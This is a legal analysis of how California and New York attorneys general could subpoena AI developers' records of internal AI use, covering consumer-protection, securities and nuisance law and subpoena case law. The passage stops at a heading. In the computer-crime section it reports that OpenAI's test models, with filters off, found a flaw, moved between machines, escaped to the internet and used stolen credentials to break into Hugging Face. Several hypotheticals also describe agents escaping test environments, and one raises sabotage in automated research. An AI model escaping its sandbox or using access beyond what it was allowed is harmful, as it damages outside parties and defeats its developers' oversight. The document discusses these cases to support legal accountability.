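Investigators can require testimony under oath and any books, records, documents or papers that are "relevant or material to the inquiry". A person who disobeys the subpoena without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. This is a stronger threat than the usual one because it applies even if no judge has ordered the person to comply. The section also requires public officers and "all other persons" to give the attorney general whatever information and help they can.

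An officer or witness who reveals a witness's name or any information from the inquiry commits a misdemeanor, unless the governor or attorney general directed the disclosure. A developer worried about leaks might prefer this secrecy, but the public could learn very little unless one of those two officials decided to publish the findings.

Section 63(8) creates no penalty for the conduct under investigation. If an inquiry found that a developer had run dangerous tests carelessly, the attorney general would need another law, such as section 349, to sue over them. A developer would have difficulty arguing that section 63(8)'s language about public peace and justice refers to crime and official corruption rather than engineering practice, because the text lists "public safety" as a separate ground.

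### The Martin Act and statements to investors

The Martin Act covers fraud in the sale and promotion of securities and commodities within or from New York. Section 63(12) took its definition of fraud from this law in 1965, and the attorney general does not have to prove intent under either. vLex's *The Investigative Authority Of The New York Attorney General* notes that courts have treated many kinds of investment as securities, including mortgage notes and a stake in a real estate venture. It also notes that some courts have denied witnesses the right to have a lawyer present during investigative testimony.

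The act matters more for AI as developers sell shares to the public. A company selling shares has to describe its business and risks to investors, and those descriptions may cover internal use. For example, a prospectus might assure investors that the company monitors all of its agents during testing. The attorney general could subpoena the monitoring records to check that claim, even if no customer had read the prospectus. A private developer that raised money from a few large funds would make fewer such statements, but the act could still cover what it told those funds.

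The act's main limit is that it requires a link to an investment. An attorney general who wanted to know only whether a test was dangerous would have to use another power. But the link could be fairly easy to show if a serious incident had been expensive or had threatened to delay a model's release.

Section 354 of the Martin Act goes beyond the subpoena power by letting the attorney general ask a judge, without first notifying the company, for an order to produce documents and testify. The judge can also issue a temporary injunction. In *Matter of James v iFinex Inc* (Gesmer, 2020), the office had used this power against the companies behind the virtual currency exchange Bitfinex and tether, a digital token that customers could supposedly redeem for a dollar.

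The companies had handed over some documents in response to subpoenas, but the attorney general then discovered they had not disclosed that a payment processor was refusing to release nearly $1 billion of Bitfinex's corporate and client money. Bitfinex's parent company was also arranging to borrow up to $900 million from tether's issuer. In April 2019 a judge ordered the companies to produce documents, stopped certain payments from tether's dollar reserves and barred them from destroying records. The judge later narrowed the restrictions but refused to cancel the order. In an AI case, a similar order could stop a developer's systems from automatically deleting logs during the investigation.

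### Companies based outside New York

The Bitfinex and Tether companies, all incorporated outside the United States, argued that New York courts had no jurisdiction over them. The appeals court disagreed because the companies' contacts with New York were closely enough related to the suspected fraud to support the investigation. New York customers had used the exchange, an executive had lived and worked in the state until at least early 2018, and the companies had used New York banks and professional firms.

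Gesmer added that an investigation needs "a far lighter showing" of jurisdiction than a lawsuit. The opinion relied on a 1961 Court of Appeals decision, *La Belle Creole*, which allowed the attorney general to investigate a foreign company if the office had a reasonable basis for believing that the company had violated a New York statute. A subpoena can be proper even if the office needs the answers to prove that the company does business in the state.

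An AI developer in San Francisco with New York subscribers and a New York office would therefore have little chance of avoiding all subpoenas from James. Its better argument would be that those contacts were unrelated to the subject of the investigation. If engineers in California ran a test on servers in Texas, New York subscriptions would have little connection with the test, but a much closer one with a claim that the developer had misled those subscribers about how it ran its tests.

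The amended section 349 expressly allows the attorney general to sue a business located outside New York for what it does in the state, and a business in New York for what it does elsewhere. A New York developer would therefore still be subject to section 349 if it moved its test servers to New Jersey.

James would find it harder to get evidence from a person with no ties to New York, such as a former engineer who had moved to Oregon. New York's own courts have been strict about subpoenas from elsewhere. New York Appellate Digest's *Subpoena Issued by the Attorney General of the US Virgin Islands* reports that one of the state's appeals courts quashed a subpoena from that attorney general because the office had issued it without any involvement by a court. James could meet the same objection in another state. If California already has the evidence, asking Bonta for it may sometimes be quicker.

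### What happens when a company refuses

If a company does not comply with a subpoena, the attorney general can apply to the Supreme Court, New York's trial court, under CPLR 2308(b). The judge must order compliance if the law authorized the subpoena, and can add costs of up to $50. That amount is too small to matter to an AI developer, so the main pressure comes from the threat of contempt if the company defies the order. In April 2022, during the investigation of Donald Trump's company, a judge held Trump in contempt for failing to produce documents and fined him $10,000 a day. Trump eventually paid $110,000.

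The attorney general must show authority to investigate and the relevance of the records, and New York courts also require some factual basis for the inquiry. In *Matter of People v Lab Worq, LLC* (2023), Justice John Kelley applied these rules to a company that ran COVID-19 testing sites. Lab Worq had advertised results within 24 to 48 hours, and customers complained of much longer waits. In February 2022 the attorney general served a subpoena with 34 demands. The company objected to some and answered others with written statements and spreadsheets. The office went to court that December and won most of what it asked for in July 2023, about 17 months after serving the subpoena.

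Kelley narrowed a demand about Lab Worq's corporate structure and struck one about its communications with contact tracers, which had nothing to do with the service it sold to consumers. But the company had to replace its curated spreadsheets with the actual documents so the attorney general's staff could do their own analysis. The same rule would help an investigator who received a developer's summary of its agents' actions but wanted the original logs.

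A company can also challenge a subpoena before the attorney general seeks to enforce it, by filing a motion to quash under CPLR 2304. A company facing Bonta's section 11181 power has to wait for a petition to enforce. Even a motion that fails can delay compliance. Monster lost, but the decision came more than two years after the subpoena. In *Lennon v Cuomo* (App Div, 1st Dept 2012), two magazine subscription companies and a lawyer succeeded in eliminating only one demand.

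A pending lawsuit does not necessarily delay a subpoena either. In *Matter of Giardina v James* (2020), the Appellate Division, First Department, refused a stay to employees of a cash advance business who sought one because their employer already faced civil suits and they feared criminal investigations. A developer facing many private suits could expect the same answer if it asked the attorney general to wait for them to finish.

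### The two states compared

New York's attorney general has some unusually strong powers for particular situations. California's attorney general can start an investigation with less evidence than New York's, and decides when a dispute over a section 11181 subpoena goes before a state judge.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main general power | Government Code sections 11180 to 11191 | Executive Law section 63(12), often with General Business Law section 349 |
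| What it covers | Matters under the Department of Justice's jurisdiction, including suspected UCL violations | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business; deceptive, unfair or abusive practices |
| Evidence needed to begin | None under section 11180 | Some factual basis |
| Main tools | Documents, objects, written questions and testimony | Documents and testimony; court orders without notice under the Martin Act |
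| Grounds that need no deceived consumer | Unlawful or unfair business practices; supervision of charities | Illegality under section 63(12); unfair practices; public safety inquiries; securities fraud |
| Who can take a dispute to state court | The attorney general, for section 11181 subpoenas | Either side |
| Consequence of refusing | Contempt after defying a court order | Contempt after defying a court order; refusal in a section 63(8) inquiry can itself be a crime |
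| Companies based elsewhere | Must produce documents if they do business in California | Must comply if their New York contacts are sufficiently related to the investigation |

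## Whether internal AI use can be a suspected violation of general law

Apart from California's supervision of charities and New York's public safety inquiries, the powers described so far depend on a suspected violation of law. An attorney general who wants a developer's records of internal AI use therefore needs an argument along these lines:

1. The attorney general may investigate suspected violations of the laws the office enforces.
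2. Some internal AI use may violate one of those laws.
3. The developer's internal records are evidence of whether it did.
4. The attorney general may therefore demand those records.

Few lawyers would dispute that existing state law applies to AI companies. California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued advisories in 2025 about the duties it places on businesses that develop, sell or use AI. It is also fairly safe to say that records of internal AI use can be evidence of a violation, though this depends on the violation suspected. If a developer tells customers that it watches every agent it runs, its own monitoring records are the best way to check, but logs of agents writing code in its research division would not show whether it exaggerated how well its chatbot answers medical questions. Where internal records would help show whether the suspected violation occurred, an attorney general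 can subpoena them, subject to the rules on relevance and breadth that courts apply to any subpoena.

The claim that internal use may break the law is much harder to defend, because neither state prohibits a company from running a powerful model on its own computers. To justify a subpoena, the office should be able to explain which law the company may have broken and how, as the Monster case showed in New York. It can do that in five main ways.

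### False statements about internal practice

A company can break the law by lying about something legal. To prove a "fraudulent" practice under the UCL, the attorney general only has to show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. A literally true statement can meet that standard if it is misleading.

The leading case on claims about a company's own operations is the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). In 1996 and 1997, news reports alleged that the Asian factories making Nike's shoes paid workers less than the legal minimum, forced them to work overtime, and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care. Marc Kasky, a California resident,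 sued Nike under the UCL and the state's false advertising law.

Nike argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which a state may ban if it is false or misleading. The court considered three elements:

- the speaker, who is typically someone in business
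- the intended audience, which is typically customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who may influence them
- the content, which must consist of factual claims about the speaker's own operations, products or services, made to promote sales

In Nike's case, the court also counted claims about how a company makes its products and who makes them as commercial speech, even if the claims appeared outside an advertisement and did not describe the products themselves.

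The comparison with factories suits AI developers fairly well. Whether a worker in Vietnam received a free lunch did not affect how the shoes fit, but Kasky could still sue. Likewise, a developer's customers might get a good chatbot from a company that barely monitors its research agents. If those agents write the code and run the experiments behind the next model, they are also part of how the company makes its product. A paragraph about internal monitoring in a new model's announcement would probably satisfy all three elements.

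The weak point is the statement's audience and purpose. A developer could say that it wrote a technical paper for other researchers, or a letter to a legislator about a pending bill, without trying to sell anything. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* criticizes the Nike decision on similar grounds. It argues that the government has extra power over commercial speech only because of that speech's connection with commercial transactions, whereas Nike was responding to a major public controversy. According to Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, a list of later citations, a California appeals court distinguished the decision in a 2025 case against McDonald's, noting that McDonald's had not been making a statement about labor practices.

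FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky* recounts that the US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the First Amendment question. The parties then settled, so no court determined whether Nike had lied. The California Supreme Court's decision remains good law in the state, but a developer with enough money could ask the US Supreme Court to take up the question again.

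The attorney general can challenge both a company's internal practice and a false statement in the same suit. Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' DNA Data* describes such a suit against the genetic testing company. Bonta alleged that 23andMe's lax security let a hacker go unnoticed for five months, and that the company kept assuring customers there had been no security incident. The company's security logs would be relevant to both allegations. The California Attorney General makes two similar allegations about OpenAI's testing.

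New York's attorney general has an easier task in some respects, because neither section 63(12) nor the Martin Act requires that a consumer be deceived. The office relied on both laws when it compared ExxonMobil's internal carbon-cost figures with what the company had told investors.

### The objection that a safety framework is only an aspiration

Developers make many of their most specific claims about internal use in their safety frameworks. A developer could object that its framework states the company's goals and opinions, and that ordinary consumers never read it. Courts generally do not treat vague promises or praise as statements of fact. No document could prove or disprove that a company "takes safety seriously", and reasonable people can disagree about whether it has reduced a risk to an "acceptable" level.

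This is a good objection to much of a typical framework, but not all of it. "A human reviews every high-severity alert within 24 hours" is a factual claim that the alert records could contradict. Under Civil Code section 1710, one of the laws Kasky accused Nike of breaking, a promise can also be deceitful if the company never intended to keep it. As for the audience, a reporter might repeat the claim, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might well read the framework.

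A developer has a better argument about purpose. Large developers must now publish frameworks, so it is less clear that they do so to promote sales. The argument is weaker for a smaller developer that published one voluntarily, since attracting customers is an obvious reason to do so.

For large developers, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes most of this dispute unnecessary. The act bans them from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about how they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. The statement need not reach a consumer, promote a product, or even be public, so the ban would cover a false summary sent privately to the Office of Emergency Services. The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the attorney general would need internal records to test that defense.

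A large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework, even if it has misled nobody. But a developer that writes "we aim to monitor our agents" has promised very little, and the act does not specify how much monitoring is enough. Careful lawyers can therefore write a framework with few definite promises for the attorney general to check.

### Unfair practices

The UCL's ban on "unfair" practices covers conduct that no other law specifically prohibits, which makes it attractive for investigating internal AI use, where there are few specific laws. But California courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require a violation of a public policy found in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. Still others apply a three-part test close to New York's new definition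 in section 349.

Suppose a developer's own tests showed that agents often escaped from a testing environment, but the developer kept using it because a secure one would have delayed a release by a week. A court weighing harm against usefulness could easily find this unfair, especially if an agent had then damaged someone's computers. The main evidence would be the test results, the estimate of the delay and the approval to continue.

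A court that required a specific public policy might look to SB 53. The Legislature found in that act that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". This finding helps the attorney general, but a developer could respond that the finding imposes no duty, and that the act mostly requires developers to publish, assess and report.

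The attorney general's main difficulty under this prong is showing an injury. Courts are used to weighing harms such as overcharged customers and stolen data, but a small chance of a catastrophe is much harder to weigh. The office may learn how serious that chance is only after it sees the company's risk assessments. That is a decent reason for a subpoena, but a company can object that the same reasoning would justify a subpoena over almost any speculative danger.

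### Borrowing SB 53 and other statutes

The UCL bans "unlawful" practices, so the attorney general can treat a violation of almost any other law as a violation of the UCL. Lawyers call this borrowing, and it can work even if the other law gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In a 1998 case against the supermarket chain Lucky Stores, the California Supreme Court let a private group sue under the UCL over alleged cigarette sales to minors, although the group could not have enforced the criminal ban on those sales directly.

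Some AI laws may depend on the UCL for enforcement. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the state's law on disclosing training data has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the UCL. By contrast, SB 53 has its own penalty, which only the attorney general can seek.

A developer could argue that the Legislature intended this penalty to be the only remedy. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill. The developer could argue that adding UCL remedies would upset that compromise. It could also point out that the act's whistleblower section expressly makes its remedies cumulative with those in all other state laws, while the penalty section does not.

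The attorney general has the better reading of the text. The restriction applies to "a civil penalty described in this section", so it does not affect other remedies. Another clause provides that the act's duties and obligations "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes the UCL. The good-faith exception would still matter, because a statement that falls within it does not violate SB 53, and a UCL claim would have no violation to borrow. The attorney general could still challenge the statement as fraudulent under the UCL, which does not require bad faith. The developer might reply that the Legislature had approved such statements, but declining to ban something in one statute does not permit it under every other.

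For a subpoena from the attorney general, though, this dispute matters less than it seems to. The office can enforce SB 53 directly, so a suspected violation is within its jurisdiction whether or not the UCL borrows the act. Borrowing would mainly affect three other things:

- **Remedies.** SB 53 provides for a penalty. Under the UCL, the attorney general could also ask for an injunction, restitution, and a further penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.
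- **Smaller developers.** SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk by any developer that has trained a large enough model, but its penalty applies only to those above the revenue threshold. The UCL could fill that gap.
- **Local prosecutors.** San Francisco's city attorney can issue investigative subpoenas over suspected UCL violations, but cannot sue for the SB 53 penalty. Without borrowing, the city attorney would need some other ground for demanding a developer's internal risk assessments.

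In New York, section 63(12) already works much like borrowing, as the Trump case showed.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an activity or condition that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In California the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Typical cases involve smoke or polluted water, but courts have extended the idea to products. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous.

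A nuisance claim suits agents that might attack any computer connected to the internet, because it does not require a false statement and lets the attorney general ask a judge to order the company to remove the danger. But the claim could fail if an agent damaged only one company's servers, which is usually a private matter. If the developer has ended the test, it can also argue that there is no danger left to remove. The attorney general would therefore have to show that the developer's ongoing testing practices endangered many people, and would need records of other escapes to do so.

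A nuisance claim about a product would be somewhat more familiar than one about internal AI use. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges that marketing, selling and distributing ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance. California's suit, by contrast, concerns how OpenAI develops and tests models internally. A Florida court could accept the theory about ChatGPT without deciding anything about an unreleased model.

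### Computer crime

California Penal Code section 502 makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission, or to cause such access. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorization. Bonta could base a civil UCL claim on a violation of either law. Neither law applies to an agent that stays on computers its developer owns or rents, but both become relevant once it accesses other computers.

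The difficulty is proving the company's state of mind. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company.

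KQED also asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion intentionally. Chaudhry said that would likely violate the federal act. But the comparison assumes intent, which an attorney general would struggle to prove. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the models to attack Hugging Face, and no court has settled whether a model's apparent intentions count as those of the company running it.

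Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The attorney general would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly, which would become easier with each escape. If engineers read an alert that an agent was using a stranger's server and let the test continue, the company could hardly say it did not know. The alert, the time someone opened it, and the messages that followed would all be in internal records.

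### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer's product page says that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally, and a former employee tells the attorney general that staff switched off the monitoring on several weekends. Either state's attorney general can investigate this as a possible false statement, even if nobody outside the company was harmed. If the developer is large enough and the promise is part of its safety framework, SB 53 gives California's attorney general a second ground for investigating, which also doesn't require outside harm.

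The developer might respond that "monitor" meant automated checks on a sample of activity, or that the people who wrote the page believed the claim. Either could be a good defense in a lawsuit, but both are poor reasons to withhold the records, because the attorney general can test either defense only by learning what the monitoring covered and what those people knew.

A developer covered by SB 53's main duties cannot stay silent about internal use, because it must publish a framework that addresses it. Failing to publish one is itself a violation. If the framework is vague, the attorney general can still investigate whether the company followed it and whether its summaries to the state were accurate.

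A company with much less revenue can stay silent. California courts generally treat silence as fraudulent only if it contradicts something the company said or hides a fact it had a duty to disclose. New York's section 63(12) expressly covers concealment, but the attorney general would still have to identify someone the silence might mislead, such as an insurer that had asked about testing. Otherwise the office would have to rely on an unfair practice, a nuisance or a violation of a specific statute, and would probably have to wait for something to go wrong. This gives smaller developers an incentive to say less about safety.

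If a developer's test agents damage an outsider's network, the attorney general's best route is probably the ban on unfair practices. The victim has suffered a real injury, and the attorney general need not prove that anyone at the company intended the attack. A computer-crime theory is also available but depends on what staff knew, and a nuisance theory requires a danger to many people.

The UCL covers a single business "act", so one attack is enough in California, as it is under New York's amended section 349. Under section 63(12), the attorney general would look for several victims or attacks. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They relied on public facts and had not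 yet seen any internal logs.

At trial, a developer that had taken sensible precautions might persuade a judge that the benefits of its research outweighed the harm. To check for those precautions, the attorney general would want records of the test environment's design, earlier alerts, and the approval to switch off the filters.

**A developer automates its research, with no public statement and no outside harm.** Suppose AI agents propose most of the developer's experiments, write the code and train the next model, while staff approve results they no longer have time to check in detail. No agent leaves the company's systems. This may be the internal use that worries safety researchers most, since mistakes or sabotage by one model could carry over into its successors. It is also the hardest to investigate under general law, because there is no false statement, no victim and no unauthorized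 access.

That leaves unfairness and nuisance, both based on harm that has not happened. The UCL allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, as the California Attorney General's *People v. Hyundai* complaint notes, so the office does not have to wait for a violation. But it still has to explain why automated research would be unfair.

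Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies are close to building AI that improves itself without human intervention and that people could no longer control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call this recursive self-improvement one of five unlawful practices and also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the complaint as of November 13, 2026.

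The plaintiffs cite the companies' own published warnings, which will make it hard for those companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite a securities filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

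But a warning about AI in general does not show that one developer's automated research is likely to hurt anyone, and the complaint also relies on cyberattacks that have already happened. The companies can add that California's Legislature considered extensive internal use and chose to require risk assessments instead of banning it. That choice does not automatically defeat a UCL claim, but it makes a judge less likely to invent a prohibition.

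Private plaintiffs under the UCL must have lost money or property, but an attorney general can sue without such a loss. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with AI threats. An attorney general would face the same difficulty as the nonprofits in explaining what is illegal about the research.

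Eight other states have addressed self-improving AI in a more conventional case. In October 2026, their attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and misleading claims about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. Their suit is based on alleged deception and injury to consumers, both of which the developer in this example has avoided.

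If that developer is large, Bonta's most realistic option is to investigate its compliance with SB 53. His office could ask whether the company assessed the risks of its automated research, followed its framework when it approved the research, and gave the state accurate summaries. This would justify demands for the assessments, the approvals and the records behind them, but probably not for the logs of every experiment. If the developer is too small for SB 53's duties to apply, California's general laws give him very little basis to investigate until an employee provides evidence of a violation or an agent escapes the company's systems. New York's attorney general could still open a public safety inquiry under section 63(8), but only with the governor's approval.

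## How courts test relevance, factual basis and breadth

Even when an attorney general has a plausible violation to investigate, a developer can object that the office has no evidence for its suspicion or has asked for far more than it needs. California courts follow a federal test that gives little weight to the objection about evidence. New York courts take that objection seriously and have thrown out several subpoenas on that ground.

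### The federal test

The US Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The federal official who enforced the Fair Labor Standards Act, a law on wages and working hours, had subpoenaed records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether the act covered them and, if so, whether they were violating it. The publishers argued that a court first had to decide whether they were covered.

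The Court disagreed, because Congress had given the official power to investigate that question. Even without a pending charge, an agency can demand documents if it has a lawful purpose, the documents are relevant, and its description of them is "adequate, but not excessive". The publishers had the burden of giving a good reason to refuse, and they had not given one.

A court might give the same answer to a developer that claimed its models were too small for SB 53 to apply. The attorney general could subpoena the training records to check the claim.

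*United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950) went further. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Morton Salt and another company to report on how they were obeying an earlier order against unfair competition. The commission had no evidence of disobedience, and the Supreme Court acknowledged that it might have had only "a curiosity". The Court upheld the demand anyway. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Under its test, a demand is valid if:

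- the agency has authority to make the inquiry
- the demand is "not too indefinite"
- the information is "reasonably relevant"

The Court added that an investigation could still exceed the agency's power if it was too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject. But neither company had asked the commission to narrow or clarify its order, and their briefs complained about expense without support. Courts review demands more strictly when they threaten protected speech or association.

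### California's version

California adopted this test in *Brovelli*, the 1961 competition case. The attorney general was investigating the concrete block industry and subpoenaed about 15 months of records from one manufacturer, Rocklite Products. Rocklite did not respond to the subpoena or to two court orders. A judge fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers jailed until it produced the documents.

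At the time, section 11187 required enforcement petitions to be filed in the county where "the hearing is pending", which might have meant that the attorney general had to begin formal proceedings first. The California Supreme Court read "hearing" to include an investigation. It reasoned that many investigations never lead to a formal hearing, and that companies could obstruct them if nobody could enforce the subpoenas. But the court annulled the contempt order because the attorney general's office had served the papers on a sales manager and an office manager without a notice that the law required.

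The court interpreted the power even more broadly in *Younger v. Jensen* (1980), which concerned natural gas distribution. As Calero recounts, the court enforced the attorney general's subpoena and accepted that an investigation could also help the office form enforcement policy or recommend legislation, though one opinion dissented on that point. *Younger* would help an attorney general who wanted to study internal AI use before proposing new rules, but the subject would still have to fall within the office's jurisdiction.

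In California, once the attorney general has met the federal test, the company must prove that the demand is too broad or too burdensome. The office does not have to serve a sworn statement of its reasons with the subpoena, but according to Calero, filing one with the petition to enforce helps the judge assess relevance.

California courts have been much stricter about medical records. In a 1979 case, the state's medical board subpoenaed the complete records of five hospital patients, with no evidence that the patients had consented. An appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena. It held that the state needed a compelling interest to override the patients' constitutional right to privacy, and criticized the board's sworn statement for giving no facts showing why the records were relevant. In 2019, in *Grafilo v. Cohanshohet* and *Grafilo v. Wolfsohn*, appeals courts also refused demands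 for patients' records from doctors suspected of overprescribing. The state had not shown how the doctors' prescribing compared with that of similar specialists.

For less intimate information, the ordinary test is usually enough. In 1987 an appeals court ordered a company to disclose its investors' names, addresses and phone numbers whether or not they consented. Calero's survey suggests that a developer probably has no privacy right of its own under the state constitution. If so, it could not use the medical cases to withhold ordinary test logs. It would have a better argument if engineers had tested a model on customers' real conversations about their health. The attorney general might then have to justify the demand with specific facts or accept redacted copies.

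### New York's demand for facts

New York's early test also focused mostly on relevance. In *Carlisle v. Bennett* (1935), the attorney general was investigating the Niagara Share Corporation's sale of securities and served four subpoenas on the financier Floyd Carlisle. According to the Appellate Division's 1935 opinion, the office wanted details of his dealings in several companies' securities since January 1925, including those for any business he was connected with. Carlisle sued to stop the attorney general from questioning him or demanding his papers.

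The Court of Appeals dismissed the suit because Carlisle should have asked a judge to vacate the subpoenas instead, as *Dawn Operators, Inc. v. Lyon* later explained. But the Court of Appeals also held that an attorney general's demands must be reasonably related to the subject under investigation and to a public purpose.

In *A'Hearn* (1969), a bar association committee subpoenaed documents while investigating the unlawful practice of law. The Court of Appeals upheld the subpoena, but it required agencies to show "some basis for inquisitorial action" as well as authority and relevance. Agencies could not conduct a general inquisition in the hope of finding a violation.

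The court decided *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers Moving & Storage Co* (1973) on that requirement. New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, Bess Myerson, suspected a moving company of charging customers up to five times its estimates. She subpoenaed almost all of its local business records since January 1971. She justified this by telling the court she had received "numerous complaints", over 85 percent of them about bills that exceeded the estimate. She did not give the number of complaints, so the percentage could have meant six out of seven. She also did not give their dates or say whether anyone had checked them.

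The Court of Appeals quashed the subpoena. Judge Charles Breitel wrote that the commissioner did not need probable cause, only more than "isolated or rare complaints by disgruntled customers". How much more depended on the breadth of the subpoena and how far the investigation had progressed, so a tentative first inquiry needed less support than a demand for all of a company's books. Breitel also wrote that *Morton Salt* did not let agencies issue subpoenas without showing any basis for them. Myerson could try again with better evidence or a narrower demand.

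In *Sussman v. New York State Organized Crime Task Force* (1976), the task force, which belonged to the attorney general's office, had subpoenaed financial records from a racetrack association. When invited to show that it was investigating organized crime in more than one county, it refused to offer any evidence and argued that the law did not require any. The Court of Appeals upheld the decision to quash. It explained in part that a grand jury witness can quickly take a dispute to a judge, but a witness under an office subpoena cannot. This difference is a good reason to be cautious about *Morton Salt*'s comparison with grand juries.

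Judge Matthew Jasen dissented. He thought the task force was trying to find out whether organized crime was involved, and wouldn't have needed to investigate if it already knew. That is a reasonable worry about any rule that demands evidence before an investigation. But the majority had not asked for proof of a crime, and the task force had offered no evidence.

Two years later, in *Napatco, Inc. v. Lefkowitz* (1978), the attorney general did offer evidence, but it was too ambiguous. He suspected Napatco of offering services that the law reserved for lawyers, and his only evidence was one piece of advertising copy and a form letter. The Court of Appeals quashed the subpoena because he had chosen the reading of these texts that was worse for the company. The lack of customer complaints would not have defeated the subpoena by itself.

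*Napatco* is the most difficult of these cases for an attorney general investigating internal AI use, because customers rarely see that use and have little reason to complain. Suspicion alone about a developer's statement that it "closely supervises" its agents would not justify a subpoena, but an engineer's message that nobody had supervised the agents for a month probably would.

### What has been enough

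In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the attorney general was investigating agreements that gave beer wholesalers exclusive territories. Brewers and wholesalers argued that earlier court decisions had established that such agreements were legal. The Court of Appeals disagreed and let the subpoenas stand. The Appellate Division later summarized the rule in *Hogan v. Cuomo* (2009), saying that the attorney general may investigate conduct whose legality is arguable. This rule helps the attorney general investigate internal AI use, because courts have decided little about it.

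*Hogan* concerned a lawyer who received a public pension after working for several school districts. As many as six had listed the lawyer as an employee at the same time, although the lawyer also ran a private practice. The attorney general suspected that the lawyer had been an independent contractor and was therefore not entitled to the pension. The court enforced a demand for documents going back to 1967 because the pension credits went back that far. It also held that the person challenging a subpoena has the burden of showing that it lacks authority, relevance or a factual basis.

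The Appellate Division applied the same rule in *Matter of Fulton Commons Care Ctr., Inc. v James* (2024). James was investigating whether a nursing home's owners had diverted money meant for patient care. Her office subpoenaed the accountant for an owner and related companies, seeking three years of their tax returns. The office had evidence of "loans" between them with "little or no paper trail", and of a rise in deaths at the home that COVID-19 only partly explained. The court ordered the accountant to comply.

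In October 2025, Justice Emily Morales-Minerva reached a similar result in *Matter of Abrams Fensterman, LLP v People* (2025). James suspected a law firm of misleading the friends and relatives of nursing home residents to collect the residents' debts. Her staff had found about 12 lawsuits in which the firm pursued people who had signed admission agreements, although these agreements generally do not make the signer personally liable. The judge found this basis sufficient and gave the firm 30 days to respond after James's office served the order.

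Courts have also upheld subpoenas in smaller investigations. In *Matter of Schneiderman v Rillen*, dozens of complaints about sick puppies justified questioning a pet shop's former veterinarian. In *Stevens Imports, Inc. v. Lack*, a few complaints about car repairs were enough to justify subpoenas because officials had followed up on the complaints first.

### Whether New York's two rules conflict

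New York courts require a factual basis for a subpoena, although judges often recite a rule that seems to make one unnecessary. Under that rule, a court should quash a subpoena only if its "futility" is "inevitable or obvious", or if the information is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". Myerson lost even though a moving company's bills are plainly relevant to whether it overcharged people.

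The best way to reconcile the rules is to require the attorney general to have facts that justify the investigation, and then to give the office the benefit of the doubt about which documents might help. The *Fulton Commons* opinion includes both rules and fits this reading, because the judges considered the evidence of diverted money before they rejected the argument that the tax returns were irrelevant.

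The cases are harder to reconcile on the burden of proof. *Hogan* puts it on the challenger, but in *Napatco* the attorney general lost because the office's own evidence was insufficient. In practice, the attorney general's staff usually submit sworn statements about what they have already found, and the company tries to show that those findings are not enough. Judges also presume that the attorney general is acting in good faith. That presumption helps an office with modest evidence, but it would probably not be enough for one that refused to provide any.

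### The Airbnb subpoena

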